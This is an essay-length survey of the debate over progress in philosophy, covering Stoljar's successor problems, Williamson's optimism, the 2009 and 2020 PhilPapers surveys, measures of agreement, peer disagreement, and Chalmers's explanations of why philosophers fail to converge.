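Stoljar argues that philosophers could have solved many problems and still seem to discuss the same ones, because philosophy's topics last while its questions change. Historians still study the fall of Rome, as they did three hundred years ago, but they ask different questions about it, and nobody infers that history has made no progress.

His main example is the mind-body problem. Descartes argued that the mind is not physical. He held that matter is nothing but extension, or taking up space. He thought we understand extension clearly through geometry, and that we also understand clearly what thinking is. Since the two have nothing in common, he concluded, thought cannot be a feature of matter. His contemporary Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's idea of mind or of matter might be incomplete. Descartes replied, in effect, that matter had no hidden features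 because it was only extension.

After Descartes died, philosophers and scientists came to think of matter as whatever fills space, and left open what that is. Stoljar concludes that Descartes's problem is solved. Perhaps thought can't arise from extension alone, but matter is more than extension, so Descartes has given us no reason to think that thought can't arise from matter. Three centuries later, Jackson asked whether the facts described by physics, chemistry and biology leave out what experiences are like. Stoljar calls this a successor problem, which concerns the same topic but doesn't depend on Descartes's view of matter.

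This answers the simple pessimistic argument that Descartes's question has been open all along because it is the same as today's, which is open. The reasoning is valid, so Stoljar has to deny that the questions are the same. He also denies that a successor question cancels the progress made on the earlier one. If a historian shows that the First World War caused the Second, people will ask what caused the First, but the historian has still discovered something.

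But it is hard to say when two questions are the same. If a question includes all the assumptions of those who ask it, every generation automatically asks new questions. Progress would then be too easy, because philosophers could dispose of a problem by losing interest in one of its assumptions. Stoljar's example does not have this fault, since we have excellent reasons to think matter is not mere extension. But physicists supplied many of those reasons, so philosophers can claim only part of the credit.

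The comparison with the historian also makes philosophy's progress look greater than it is. The historian's answer, "the First World War", still answers the original question after the next one arises. Descartes wanted to know whether his mind could exist without his body, but the discovery about matter only refutes one argument that it could. Stoljar is careful to say only that we have lost Descartes's reason for rejecting materialism, not that materialism is true.

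Much of Stoljar's disagreement with Chalmers is therefore about which questions to count. Chalmers's list of big questions includes "What is the relationship between mind and body?", worded so that Descartes and Jackson could both have asked it. Stoljar treats those words as the name of a topic. I could accept everything Stoljar says about the history and still agree with Chalmers that the question on his list is unanswered, and that is the question most people bring to philosophy. Stoljar's argument works much better against Dietrich's claim that philosophy has not advanced in three thousand years, because philosophers have dropped a false theory of matter and every argument that relied on it.

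In his reply to Stoljar, also called *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* (2018), Peter Slezak argues that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century, and that Stoljar can overlook them because, by his own admission, he avoids historical evidence. If Slezak is right, some old problems remain unsolved. A few such cases would not refute Stoljar, who claims only that reasonably many problems have been solved, but they show why he needs more than a handful of successes. His examples come from Descartes and Hume, who are central figures, but he picked those problems because he thinks they are solved. To support "reasonably many", he would have to take all the big problems of some period and count how many have been solved since.

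### More knowledge in each generation

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that in many areas philosophers know much more than they did a few decades ago, and that their predecessors could have said the same. He accepts that philosophers still disagree about fundamentals, but thinks their best theories are far better developed than they used to be. This fits his view that philosophy is not a special case among disciplines. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophical Methodology* (2025) describes that view as the claim that philosophy has the usual goals of an inquiry, uses the usual methods, and has a reasonable expectation of success.

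One good candidate for such knowledge is the distinction between what is necessary, meaning what could not have been otherwise, and what is a priori, meaning what someone can know without evidence from experience. Philosophers mostly assumed that a truth with one of these properties also had the other. Kripke argued that a truth can have either one alone. On his account, water is necessarily H2O, but chemists needed experiments to discover that. Conversely, if I define "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment, I know without measuring that the stick is one metre long at that moment, although it could have been longer if someone had heated it. Even a philosopher who rejects both examples may need the distinction to explain why.

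Lewis's result about conditionals is an even clearer case, because it has a short proof. Write "A → B" for "if A, then B", and suppose that its probability always equals the probability of B given A, including after we learn something new. Whatever "A → B" means, we can work out its probability by considering separately what happens if B is true and if B is false:

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not B) × P(not B)

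Once we have learned that B is true, the probability of B given A is 1. By our supposition, the probability of "A → B" is then 1 as well. Once we have learned that B is false, both are 0. The right-hand side therefore reduces to P(B), so P(A → B) = P(B). But we supposed that P(A → B) is the probability of B given A, so that probability must also equal P(B). This means that learning A can never make B more or less likely.

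That is absurd, because the probability that a fair die lands on six is 1/6, but the probability that it lands on six given that it lands on an even number is 1/3. Some philosophers conclude that conditionals don't state facts and so can't be true or false in the ordinary way. Others restrict the cases in which the two probabilities must match. They still disagree about which to choose, but they all know that they can't keep the whole supposition.

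Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 did something similar to formalism in the philosophy of mathematics. David Hilbert had hoped to treat mathematics as a system of formulas and rules, and to prove by very simple methods that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that if a system is consistent, has rules that can be checked mechanically, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then it can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Since Hilbert's simple methods were supposed to be weaker than the whole system, his plan could not work as he had conceived it. The theorems also show that mathematical truth cannot be the same as provability in one such system. But a formalist who thinks mathematics is only a game with symbols, and that its formulas are not true at all, can accept both theorems.

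The theorems of Gödel and Lewis are secure partly because they have proofs. They show that philosophers can gain lasting knowledge when they turn part of a question into mathematics. Most philosophical questions don't allow that, so Kripke's distinction is better evidence for Williamson's general claim. Kripke supported it with examples and arguments rather than a proof, yet hardly any philosopher now conflates necessity with the a priori.

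These results resemble those in Chalmers's informal list of widely accepted arguments, most of which are negative. Stoljar's account explains why most are negative, since many of them show that some limit is wrong. For example, the case of the perfect actor refutes the claim that pain is simply behaviour, and the case of the surgeon who takes organs refutes the claim that only well-being matters to what we should do. Chalmers sees these as smaller results that leave the big questions open, while Stoljar can treat them as solutions to a series of boundary problems. But he has to admit that philosophers usually refuted only the simplest version of a theory.

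According to Daily Nous' *Progress & New Ideas in Philosophy*, Richard Pettigrew defends papers that take an earlier answer, find a case where it fails, and change it just enough to cover that case. Critics compare such repairs to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers kept adding to save Ptolemy's system. But a theory that has been repaired many times has at least faced many objections, and its supporters know which cases it can handle. Still, supporters can repair a false theory just as easily, as Ptolemy's followers did.

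### Understanding as the aim

Some optimists think philosophers have been judged by the wrong goal. Todd Moody argued in 1986 that philosophy makes a different kind of progress from science. Others count new distinctions, questions or thought experiments as progress. A growing number say philosophy aims at understanding. Arnon Keren argues in a 2023 paper, discussed by Dellsén and colleagues, that philosophers progress by better understanding philosophical problems themselves. On his view, someone who sees why free will is puzzling, and what she would have to give up to accept each solution, has made progress even if she doesn't know which solution is right.

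John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau set a stricter standard for progress. They say philosophy progresses by constructing theories that provide understanding, and such theories must be supported by reasons, coherent, orderly, illuminating, robust and highly accurate. A wider range of theories is not enough to meet this standard, since a philosopher could add ten theories of free will without bringing anyone closer to an accurate one.

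Dellsén and colleagues define understanding as an accurate and comprehensive picture of what depends on what. They value distinctions and questions without counting them all as progress. A new distinction can improve the picture directly. Before Kripke, people treated necessity and the a priori as one thing, and afterwards they could ask separately what each depends on. Other contributions only make progress more likely. Their example is the idea of moral luck. Two people drive home drunk, and one hits a pedestrian while the other happens to meet nobody. We blame the first driver more, although both had the same control over what happened. Naming this puzzle did not explain blame, but it started a debate that may. Even a defence of a badly mistaken theory can help in this way, if it shows what believing the theory would commit us to. Confused questions and useless distinctions can also hold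 people back.

Dellsén and colleagues also ask who is supposed to benefit from philosophical progress. If a few philosophers came to understand exactly what parents owe their children but told nobody, their own children might be better cared for. Dellsén and colleagues deny that philosophy would have made any meaningful progress, because other parents would be no better placed than before.

The obvious objection is that all this lowers the aim. Chalmers raised it about better arguments and new positions, and Dellsén and colleagues agree that some optimists count too much as progress. New thought experiments are easy to produce. If each one counts, philosophy does progress, but a pessimist can concede the word "progress" and ask why anyone should care about it. The original worry, that philosophers have not found the answers, would remain. *A Case for Optimism around Philosophical Progress*,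 a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, avoids this objection by defending philosophy's progress as an inquiry like the sciences.

Dellsén and colleagues also set philosophy a demanding aim. If we understood what justice depends on, they say, we could explain why one society is more just than another and change what makes a society unjust. Such understanding is worth having, but it requires a roughly correct account of justice. It is therefore hardly easier to reach than truth, and a philosopher who doubts that we know which theory of justice is right should also doubt that we know how well we understand justice. Keren's kind of understanding is much easier to be sure of, since two philosophers can agree on what each theory of justice would commit them to while disagreeing about which is true. It would help a legislator avoid inconsistent laws and see what she was giving up, but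 not identify which laws were just.

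## How far philosophers agree, and whether disagreement matters

Pessimists such as van Inwagen and optimists such as Stoljar both make claims about how much philosophers agree. For a long time these claims rested on anecdote, but we can now check some of them against surveys of professional philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020.

### Thirty questions in 2009

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports the results of the first PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers, the regular faculty of 99 leading departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed the survey. Sixty-two of the departments were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that the list of departments strongly favours analytic philosophy, so we can learn little from the survey about other traditions.

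The survey had 30 questions, each with two to four short labels as answers, such as "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it. They could also say that they were undecided, accepted an intermediate view, or found the question too unclear to answer.

The most popular answer, with 81.6%, was roughly that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. It was followed by scientific realism, the view that our best theories describe the world roughly as it is (75.1%), atheism (72.8%), and the view that some knowledge is a priori (71.1%). Three more answers had over 60%. On the other 23 questions, including several major ones, the leading answer had less than 60%. For example, 59.1% were compatibilists, who think we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. The leading moral theory, deontology, on which some actions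 are wrong whatever their results, had only 25.9%.

These figures depend partly on how we count people who chose none of the main answers. If we leave them out, compatibilism rises to 69%, physicalism rises from 57% to 68%, and eleven of the leading answers reach about 70%. But many of these people had considered the question and were undecided or rejected the choice. They don't agree with the majority, so leaving them out would overstate how much the field has settled.

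Specialists often answer differently from other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers found an average gap of about nine percentage points across all the answers, but the gap on atheism was much larger. Leaving out the "other" answers, 87% of philosophers outside the philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 21% of those who specialised in it. This is awkward for Chalmers, whose clearest case of convergence is the shift towards atheism, because most of the people who have studied the arguments most closely reject atheism. Theists may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, in which case their views came before their expertise. We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap this explains.

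### What changed by 2020

Bourget and Chalmers ran the second survey in October and November 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers from many more departments and countries than in the first survey, all of whom worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, which now had 100 questions. Everyone answered the same 40, including the original 30, and at least ten of the other 60.

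To compare the two years fairly, Bourget and Chalmers used only the answers from 100 departments similar to those in the first survey. In those 100 departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers responded. The table gives the results for six big questions, and the totals include undecided and "other" answers.

| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% |
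| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Moral facts | There are some | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral theory | Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |

Five of the six leading answers gained support, each by less than four points. If we treat the respondents as random samples of their departments, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

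Other views moved further. Bourget and Chalmers measured this by "swing", which is the change in how far an answer's share is above or below the average share of the answers on offer. For example, the share choosing classical logic, the standard kind, fell from 51.6% in 2009 to 39.8% in 2020, while the share choosing a non-classical alternative rose from 15.4% to 17.0%. Non-classical logic went from 18.1 points below the average of the two to 11.4 below, a swing of 6.7 points, although its own share rose by only 1.6 points. Most of what classical logic lost went to "other", partly because the 2020 form made it easier to accept both kinds of logic, and the comparison counted people who did so as "other".

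The largest swing was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the word "know" applies by the same standard in every conversation. Its main rival, contextualism, gained 5.1 points. On a contextualist view, in casual conversation I can truly say that I know the bank is open, but perhaps not when I will lose my house if I'm wrong. In 2009 more philosophers thought aesthetic value was objective than subjective, but in 2020 slightly more thought it was subjective. This shift moved the field away from its specialists in aesthetics, who had favoured objectivity by about three to one in 2009.

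Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both surveys. Most swings were under two points, which fits Dietrich's description of colleagues who argue for years and never change sides.

Surveys eleven years apart can rule out rapid convergence on these questions, but not slow convergence. Dietrich himself says scientific disputes end when a new generation takes over, and most careers last much longer than eleven years. If compatibilism kept gaining 3.7 points every eleven years, it would reach 95% in about a century. Two surveys are too few to justify that extrapolation, but their similar results are compatible with a large change over the two centuries that Chalmers has in mind.

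### Putting a number on agreement

Chalmers wants to compare agreement in different fields, so he needs a measure that works for questions with different numbers of answers. He suggests Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is how often pairs of respondents actually disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. If chance on a yes/no question means that everyone tosses a coin, Dₑ is 0.5. When the real answers split 60/40, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.5 = 0.04, barely above the 0 expected by chance. An 80/20 split gives an alpha of 0.36, and a 99/1 split gives 0.96.

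If we leave out "other" answers, the surveys' score on this scale rose from 0.44 in 2009 to 0.51 in 2020 for the question about God, and from 0.12 to 0.14 for the question about physicalism. On this scale, even philosophers' strong majorities are far from the near-unanimity we expect on a settled question in physics.

Alpha in this simple form measures how divided people are, not which side they are on. If support for a theory rises from 40% to 60%, alpha is 0.04 before and after, although the majority view has reversed. Chalmers therefore suggests adapting it to measure agreement with one particular answer. Alpha can also count some disagreements as larger than others, so that two philosophers who defend slightly different kinds of physicalism count as disagreeing less with each other than with someone who believes in souls.

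### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Without historical surveys of philosophers' views, Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. Of the 23 mathematical problems that Hilbert set in 1900, about ten have been solved to everyone's satisfaction and seven have been partly solved. Chalmers says that philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none.

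The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lists had different purposes. Hilbert was choosing research problems that he hoped mathematicians would solve. Russell was introducing general readers to philosophy, so he wrote about questions that had lasted for centuries, such as whether we can know that physical objects exist. Similar questions about mathematics are also unsettled. In the 2020 survey, the most popular listed answer to the question about the foundations of mathematics got only 21%.

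The first problem on Hilbert's list, the continuum hypothesis, raises both kinds of question. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians agree on that result, but people still disagree about whether the hypothesis is nonetheless either true or false. Of the philosophers who answered this question in 2020, 38% thought the hypothesis had a definite truth value and 29% thought it didn't.

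Chalmers can reply that these remaining disputes are philosophical, which confirms that philosophical questions are the ones that stay open. The lists probably exaggerate the gap between the fields, but the gap is real. To match Hilbert's record, philosophers would need to name about ten large problems from 1900 that everyone now regards as solved, and I doubt anyone could.

Mathematics is also an unusually demanding standard. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton report a study in which astrophysicists said, on average, that there was "some" disagreement about cosmic rays. They also quote two cognitive scientists who called a long dispute about simple reasoning "a small disaster" for their field. Cappelen claims that economists agree no more about their big questions than philosophers do. Chalmers could accept that, because he leaves the social sciences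 out of his comparison and allows that they may have converged less. But the comparison is still relevant to philosophers who are ashamed of their field, because it shows that some other fields have the same trouble.

### Agreement that nobody mentions

The surveys give some support to Frances's point that philosophers rarely discuss what they agree on. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess the results, and the 216 from the target group who did so were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average. For instance, they expected an even split on whether some sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what the words mean, but 71% of those who took a side said yes. On 19 of the 30 questions, the guessers correctly identified the most popular answer but underestimated its support. This is some evidence that philosophers exaggerate their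 disagreements, though unsure people tend to guess near an even split, which would produce some of the same pattern.

In the 2020 survey, 95 percent of respondents said that some adult humans are conscious, and only two people denied it. Frances is surely right that there are many such uncontroversial claims, but most of them were obvious before any philosopher defended them. Agreement counts as progress only if philosophers did something to produce it.

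Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about the theories meant to answer them. In the 2020 survey, 82% said that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% said that capital punishment is wrong. No moral theory had the support of 40%. A philosopher can therefore be confident of some moral conclusions without knowing which theory explains them, as in Dietrich's example of slavery. But we can't tell from the survey whether these majorities come from philosophical argument or from political views that philosophers share with other academics.

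More surprisingly, 24% of those who answered the question in 2020 still chose "justified true belief" as their analysis of knowledge, even though Gettier's refutation of it is the usual example of something philosophers agree on. Perhaps some of them reject Gettier's verdict about Smith, and others use "justified" in a stricter sense that rules his case out. We can't tell these groups apart from that answer alone. If many respondents reject the verdict, even van Inwagen's best example of agreement is weaker than he thought.

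Cappelen has criticised the method of the 2009 survey at length, as well as Chalmers's use of its results. Dellsén and colleagues report that Cappelen, Frances and Stoljar all suggest the survey may misrepresent how far philosophers agree. Two features of its design give reason for that worry. Bourget and Chalmers chose topics that philosophers widely discuss, and people mostly discuss what they disagree about. The short labels for the answers are also ambiguous, as Bourget and Chalmers admit, so two people can choose different labels without disagreeing. When asked to choose between empiricism and rationalism, 10% of respondents said the question was too unclear to answer.

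The first of these problems does little to weaken Chalmers's thesis, because it is about the big questions, which are disputed almost by definition. The second is more serious, but clearer questions could reveal either more or less disagreement, since two people who choose "physicalism" may have quite different views of the mind.

### Can anyone know the answer when experts disagree?

Suppose the surveys are roughly right. It isn't obvious why disagreement should prevent progress, since one side of a dispute may well have found the truth. The usual explanation relies on peer disagreement, which is disagreement between people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning. Imagine a philosopher who believes physicalism. The argument goes like this:

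1. Many of the colleagues who reject physicalism are her peers.
2. When a peer disagrees with her, she gets evidence that she may have misjudged the arguments.
3. If enough peers disagree, this evidence is so strong that she is no longer justified in believing physicalism.
4. Knowledge requires justification, so she doesn't know that physicalism is true, even if it is.
5. The same reasoning applies to her opponents, so nobody knows whether physicalism is true.
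6. Progress consists in gaining knowledge, so philosophers have made no progress on this question.

The second and third steps rest on a view called conciliationism, which is very plausible in simple cases. If two equally careful people add up the same bill and get different totals, neither should be sure of their own total until they have checked, because the disagreement is evidence about how well each of them did the sum.

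Some philosophers reject the first step because true peers are rare. Two experts on the mind will have read different papers and thought hardest about different arguments. This reply seems weak to me. If several good colleagues reject a doctor's diagnosis, she should worry even if none of them has exactly her training.

The third step is easier to resist. Chalmers says that no number of peers who denied the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. That is convincing, but few philosophical claims are that certain, and physicalism isn't one of them. Others think that knowledge depends on whether a belief was formed reliably, and that a reliable reasoner can keep her knowledge when others disagree. Also, many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard its supporters should not be very confident of it.

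In the 2020 survey, 70% of respondents said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, a peer and I can disagree without either of us having made a mistake. But if the evidence permits both answers, it is hard to see how either of us could claim to *know* that our own is correct.

### One searcher finds the coin

Cappelen tries to avoid the problem by arguing that a group can know something even if its members don't agree on it. As Dellsén and colleagues describe it, he compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin. If one of them finds the coin, the whole group can say "we found it". Likewise, if one philosopher comes to know a truth, philosophers collectively know it.

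The comparison leaves out that someone who finds a gold coin can end the search by showing it to the others. In philosophy, many people claim to have found the answer, but the others are not convinced and keep looking. One of them may be right, but someone who needs to use the answer is no better off until she can tell which one is correct.

This is why Chalmers ties collective knowledge to agreement. He thinks the most popular answers in 2009, such as atheism, might barely qualify, though he calls even that a bold claim, and he finds it implausible that physicalism and compatibilism do. Cappelen could insist that "we know" is true whenever one of us knows. Their disagreement would then be partly about words, since both could accept that an individual knows the answer and that the rest of the field can't yet use that knowledge.

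### Which kinds of progress need agreement

The peer-disagreement argument works only if progress requires knowledge or something close to it. If we measure progress by truthlikeness, philosophers' theories can get closer to the truth whether or not anyone is justified in believing them. If we measure it by understanding, as Dellsén and colleagues do, a published theory can put readers in a position to understand more even if most of them reject it. If we measure it by solved problems, a school can solve a problem by its own standards while other schools ignore it.

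Dellsén and colleagues distinguish this argument from another, that disagreement leaves the field without an answer of its own. If philosophers are evenly split about free will, philosophy accepts no single theory whose closeness to the truth we can measure. This would threaten truthlikeness as a measure of progress, as well as knowledge. But we could instead average the accuracy of each philosopher's view, and in the earlier example of animals that feel pain, that average rose as agreement fell. Dellsén and colleagues add that disagreement can sometimes help cause progress as well as hold it back.

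*Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy* challenges a different assumption, that the main goal of philosophy is to find or know the true answers to the big questions. Chalmers suspects that this is most philosophers' main motive. In the 2020 survey, however, 56% chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Those who chose understanding might still be disappointed to understand a question better and never learn its answer, but we can't assume that they all judge their field as Chalmers does.

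### Is agreement a sign of truth?

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) questions our assumption so far that more agreement would be good news. Agreement on a falsehood isn't progress, so we should want philosophers to agree only if their agreement is a sign that they are right.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose people answer a yes/no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being correct. The majority in a group of three is correct about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is correct about 98% of the time. As the group grows, the chance approaches 100%. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being correct, the majority in a group of 101 is correct about 2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

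Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough for the theorem, because they read each other's arguments but make up their own minds. But she doubts that we have good reason to think they are right more than half the time, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research suggests that intelligent people are just as prone to this bias. Smith concludes that, for many philosophical questions, agreement gives us no reason to believe the answer.

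The surveys give some support to her doubts. In 2009, of the philosophers who chose one of the three main moral theories, 38% chose the most popular. If at most one of these theories is true, at least 62% of those philosophers chose a false one. The second survey also found that the order of questions affected some answers. It asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Among respondents who would not push the man, 84% of those who saw the diversion case first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. The order of the cases has nothing to do with what is right, though Bourget and Chalmers note that such a strong effect may be unusual.

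Olson's *Epistemic Progress Despite Systematic Disagreement* discusses an argument that starts from the same worry. The best explanation of so much disagreement may be that at least some philosophers are unreliable, and we don't know which. Unlike the argument about peers, this one works even if some philosophers are much better than others, provided we can't identify the better ones.

Smith's conclusion seems too strong to me. She shows we can't apply the theorem with confidence, but agreement could still be some evidence of truth when people who began with opposite biases reach the same view. If a committed theist becomes an atheist, or the reverse, a bias towards her old beliefs can't explain the change. The surveys suggest such conversions are rare, so this evidence is usually missing.

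## Why philosophers converge less than scientists, and whether better reasoners would help

Chalmers thinks philosophers don't converge because opponents can easily reject a premise, a problem he calls premise deniability. He calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and steps that a community thinks nobody could deny without giving up a great deal. Mathematicians and scientists have decisive arguments for surprising conclusions, but philosophers have very few for positive answers to the big questions.

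### An argument and the ways out of it

The zombie argument against physicalism, which Chalmers defends, is a good example. A zombie in this sense is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It says "ouch" when it stubs its toe but feels nothing.

1. We can coherently conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but in which everyone is a zombie.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it could have existed.
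3. If it could have existed, the physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious, and physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

In the 2009 survey, 16% of philosophers said that zombies are inconceivable, which means rejecting premise 1. They have to claim that the description of a zombie hides a contradiction, although nobody has found one that most philosophers can see. This weakens their position but doesn't rule it out, because people sometimes think they can conceive of things that make no sense.

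A larger group, 36%, said that zombies are conceivable but impossible, which means rejecting premise 2. They can point out that someone who knows no chemistry seems able to conceive of water without hydrogen, though if Kripke is right, that is impossible. Chalmers usually replies that this person is imagining something possible, a world with some other clear liquid in its rivers, and describing it wrongly. It is hard to say the same about pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain. So these physicalists need a special explanation of why zombies seem possible, and many have developed one based on the peculiar way we think about our own experiences.

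Another 23% said that zombies are possible. They avoid both of these problems but have to give up physicalism. Physics provides good evidence that physical events have sufficient physical causes, so if experience isn't physical, it seems to have no physical effects. A zombie would say "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons that we do. Chalmers describes a debate in the zombie world between a zombie Chalmers, who says that experiences exist, and a zombie Daniel Dennett, who says that they don't, and concludes that the zombie Dennett is right. Physicalists find it hard to see how the real Chalmers can know that he is conscious when a creature with the same brain makes the same claim and is wrong.

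Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number is harder to reject. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list is missing at least one prime. For example, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor or that a remainder of 1 means a number doesn't divide exactly. Either denial would mean giving up ordinary arithmetic. A physicalist who rejects a premise about what we can conceive gives up much less.

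Scientists can also save a theory from unwelcome evidence by changing a background assumption. Chalmers says they often reject the theory anyway, because they agree that the revised versions are untenable. Philosophers seldom agree on which revisions are untenable. More arguments don't help much, since one reply can often answer several. For example, a physicalist who can explain why zombies seem possible can use much the same explanation against Jackson's argument about colour vision.

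Van Inwagen infers from philosophers' disagreements that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds, meaning that none would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion and also heard from an ideal opponent. Chalmers replies that real philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show this. Some of the premises that philosophers now deny may be ones that no reasonable person would deny. If so, beings more reasonable than we are could gain knowledge from arguments we already have. But he also notes that the most able philosophers disagree about as much as the others, so greater ability doesn't seem to bring agreement, at least within the human range.

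### Seven explanations

Chalmers admits that premise deniability is close to a restatement of the problem, because we still need to know why philosophers have so few undeniable premises. He discusses seven deeper explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right. He does not work out what each would imply if many more people, or much more able people, worked on the big questions, so the inferences about that in the rest of this discussion are this report's, not his.

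The most popular explanation among philosophers is that questions leave philosophy once people learn how to settle them. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language, is a recent example. The questions that remain in philosophy are therefore the unsettled ones, however quickly others are settled. Chalmers accepts this up to a point, but it doesn't explain why a particular question has stayed open for two thousand years. The new fields also left some of the big questions behind. Psychologists, for instance, have not settled how the mind is related to the body. If the explanation were complete, more and better reasoners would develop new methods sooner, and more questions would leave philosophy. Philosophers would seem to have made no more progress even though people knew much more, so agreement among philosophers would be a poor measure of what the extra work had achieved.

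Philosophers may also fail to converge because some questions have no true answer. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics, and of some questions about what exists, but he objects that it doesn't explain disagreement on many other questions. Even if there are no moral facts, we still have to explain why philosophers can't agree on whether there are any. Where a question does have no true answer, no amount of intelligence will find one. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, a book about van Inwagen's work, makes a similar point that if a question is nonsense, even a god would have nothing to discover. Better reasoners could still show that a question has no answer, which would save others from looking for one. If they all gave the same answer to such a question, something other than its truth would have to explain their agreement, such as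 having had the same training.

Philosophers may also use the same words for different things. One calls an action free if the person acted on her own wishes, and another only if she could have done something else in exactly the same circumstances. Both can be right in their own sense of the word. Chalmers thinks debates about free will and language are partly verbal in this way, but he says a real disagreement often remains once the words are clear. In the free will debate, it might be about which kind of freedom a person needs to deserve punishment. He also finds this explanation implausible for the most basic concepts, including those in the mind-body problem and many moral questions.

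Extra labor should help a great deal with verbal disputes. Someone has to go through a large literature and restate each position without the disputed word, which takes patience more than brilliance. This would shorten the list of open questions, but the hardest would probably remain.

Philosophical claims are also far from any data that could test them. Chalmers replies that the same is true of claims about the distant past and the very small, many of which scientists have settled. It is true of mathematics too. If mathematicians' axioms and intuitions count as data, we have to ask why philosophers have nothing similar, which was the original question.

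Even when scientists supply relevant data, philosophers usually need a further premise to connect the data to their question. Chalmers says that when philosophers argue from neuroscience to a conclusion about consciousness, this premise is usually about as controversial as the conclusion. Presentism, the view that only the present exists, is a partial exception. Relativity challenges it because observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events are happening now. Modified versions of presentism still have serious defenders.

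How much better reasoners could help with remote data depends on what is missing. If we already have the data but the chain of inference is very long, better reasoners could follow it further, and more people could check each step. But suppose two theories of consciousness agree about everything a crab's body and brain will do, and disagree only about whether the crab feels anything. Observing the crab more, or thinking more about those observations, would not favor either theory, so we would need some other reason to choose between them.

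### Careers, biases and evolution

The other explanations are about philosophers themselves. Philosophers may get more credit than scientists for disagreeing, or be more tolerant of dissent, and powerful teachers can influence a whole generation. In 1951 Quine attacked the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what they mean. The idea was unpopular for decades, and Chalmers thinks Quine's position in the profession was part of the reason. By 2009, about nine years after Quine's death, most philosophers in the survey accepted the idea. But scientists have careers and powerful teachers too, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such differences alone explain why people have converged so much more in the human genome project than on the mind-body problem.

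*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes another oddity of the profession. Philosophers have divided the big questions into smaller, more technical topics, which makes sense if they rely on one another's findings, as scientists do. Yet doubt has persisted about whether anyone should accept a philosophical view on an expert's word. If readers must judge every argument for themselves, a much larger profession will mostly produce more work than anyone can judge.

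New reasoners might be more useful if they had no position to defend. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Chalmers has the impression that this argument persuaded more people than his arguments against physicalism, a subject on which people already had stronger opinions.

If ideal reasoners would agree, then our failure to agree must come at least partly from flaws in our reasoning. Chalmers complains that we also need to know what the flaws are and why they do so much more damage in philosophy than in physics. More people would help under the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, but not if a shared flaw made most of them wrong. The research on bias that Smith discusses suggests that greater intelligence may not remove such a flaw. A mind with different flaws from ours could be more useful than a faster mind with the same ones, because we could compare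 its conclusions with our own.

Those flaws may be a result of evolution. Our ancestors had to find food and get on with their neighbors, and a gift for metaphysics would hardly have helped. Chalmers replies that a gift for abstract mathematics wouldn't have helped much either, but people can do abstract mathematics. If evolution is still the right explanation, more people would have the same limits, and to get past them we would have to change our brains or find a different kind of mind.

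Chalmers concludes that nobody has yet explained what is special about philosophical questions. If different obstacles affect different questions, extra labor will help much more with some than with others. It could resolve much of the verbal disagreement in the free will debate and still not help with a moral question that has no answer.

### McGinn on the limits of the mind

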